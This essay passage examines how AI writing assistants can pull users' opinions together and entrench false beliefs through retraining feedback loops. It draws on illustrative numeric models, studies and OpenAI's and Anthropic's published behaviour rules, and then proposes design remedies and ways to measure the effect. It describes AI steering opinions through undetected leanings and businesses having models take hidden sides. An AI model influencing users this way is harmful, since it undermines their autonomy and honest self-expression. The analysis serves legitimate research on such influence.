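When many people use the same AI system, their opinions can converge even if the system has no overall bias. In the same illustrative model, suppose one user's view is 20, another's is 60 and the system leans towards 40, midway between them. Their first drafts express views of 26 and 54, which cuts the visible gap from 40 points to 28, but the views they hold are still 37.6 points apart. After ten uses with no pull back towards each person's starting view, the gap between their held views shrinks to about 21.5 points, while their average stays at 40. With a pull of 0.5, that gap settles at about 35.7 points.

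A developer who trained the next model on these AI-assisted drafts would underestimate how much people disagree. That model might then suggest a narrower range of opinions, and its users' drafts would also become training data.

Retraining on users' text can also correct a leaning. In the first example, suppose the company retrained the system after every use so that its leaning matched the latest draft. The system's leaning would fall from 70 to 49 and then to about 44, and the user would end up near 42.4 even without any pull back. The outcome would be worse if training on human ratings kept raising the leaning.

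*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines a more serious outcome, in which such a loop leaves a whole population confident in false beliefs. The paper uses a Bayesian model, which describes how people should revise their beliefs as evidence arrives. It attributes lock-in to the feedback loop and too much trust in the AI.

Chatbots and their users can reinforce each other's beliefs. Suppose ten neighbours each tell a chatbot that closing their street would halve local traffic, and a later version trained on their messages repeats the claim to all of them. If they take this as independent confirmation, they become more confident even though nobody has measured the traffic. Their next messages will sound more certain, and a chatbot trained on those messages may too.

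The paper's simulations also ended in lock-in, and diversity was visibly falling before then. Simulations can show that a mechanism works under the chosen assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. The paper therefore also looks at WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and finds that the diversity of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which it describes as partial support.

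The WildChat result is not evidence of lock-in among real people, because a new version of the chatbot can also attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks.

Conversations can also become narrower without making people's beliefs false. The evidence that AI makes texts more alike is stronger, since Agarwal's experiment randomly assigned people to write with AI. But the experiment didn't include training a new model on those texts, so it tested only one part of the loop.

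### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI tells its models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. It reasons that "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". The later updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are mostly about other topics, such as teenagers and false premises.

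OpenAI says its models should be objective by default, but users can ask for an argument on any side, and businesses that build products on the models can have them take a side. OpenAI gives the example of a business that has the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and notes that users may not know about the instruction. A business could therefore build something like the slanted autocomplete that Jakesch and colleagues tested. However, OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, and the company also promises not to allow large-scale manipulation.

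In two of the document's examples, a user asks the model to write something for them. When a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should first ask about him instead of producing a generic card. When a user who is quitting their job tomorrow wants a resignation letter, the model should pause and mention that they had wanted a stable income to save for a home.

The pause may prevent a serious mistake, but it also lets an old preference influence whether someone acts on a new one. In Yang's investment experiment, fewer people sent the cancellation they had asked for when the assistant reopened the decision by citing their earlier reason. However, OpenAI requires the model to respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern.

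OpenAI requires agents to work within an agreed scope that covers costs, side effects and when to ask for approval. Permission must also expire, which might have stopped Ruth's agent from relying on permission she gave weeks earlier. OpenAI warns against asking for approval too often, because users may start to confirm everything out of habit.

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement in Claude to giving it strict rules, though it accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. A commentary in Lawfare describes the document's values, including "people's autonomy and right to self-determination", as distinctly Western, so even a model that follows them perfectly might not suit everyone it writes for.

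Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent about its own political opinions. Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude cover only sincere statements, so writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is a sensible test for deliberate manipulation, but it doesn't work for a leaning that nobody has noticed, because Claude can't disclose it.

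Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether models treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality. A model could do well on such a test and still distort what people say, for example by making left-wing and right-wing writers sound more extreme by the same amount.

These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

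### Changing the design

An assistant could ask for the user's opinion before showing any text, but this doesn't seem to be enough by itself to prevent influence. In both Röttger's study and the second autocomplete experiment, people stated their opinions first and the AI still influenced them. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so it may have helped a little.

The kind of input the assistant asks for probably matters more. In Röttger's study, the writer's own sentences reduced the distortion, but a list of reasons hardly did. An assistant that asked for a few rough sentences might therefore represent people better than one that asked for bullet points.

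Software can also compare drafts with a recorded opinion. Reranking does this with a predicted opinion, though writers like the result somewhat less. But a record can go out of date. In the illustrative model, an assistant that asked again before the eleventh use would record 53.8 and treat it as the user's own view. If it kept the original 40, it would ignore any good reasons the user had since found for changing their mind.

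Another option is to show suggestions from opposing sides. The closest test, the chat-room experiment by Huq and colleagues, measured whom people talked to, so it doesn't show whether such suggestions would protect anyone's opinions.

Showing people suggestions from opposing sides may not make their writing balanced, since people accept more of the suggestions they already agree with. Opposing suggestions could also distort firm opinions by pulling them towards the middle. If an assistant offers suggestions at 10 and 70 on an opinion scale, a user at 40 who draws equally on both stays at 40, but a user at 80 who does the same moves towards the middle. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to receive one-sided suggestions, opposing suggestions or none, and measure both what they write and their later opinions.

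Companies could also directly measure how much AI suggestions change users' opinions. They could switch off suggestions for a randomly chosen group of volunteers for a few weeks, then survey the opinions of both that group and one that kept the suggestions. This would require collecting people's political views, which a company could misuse to target them. Independent researchers could run the surveys and give the company only the averages.
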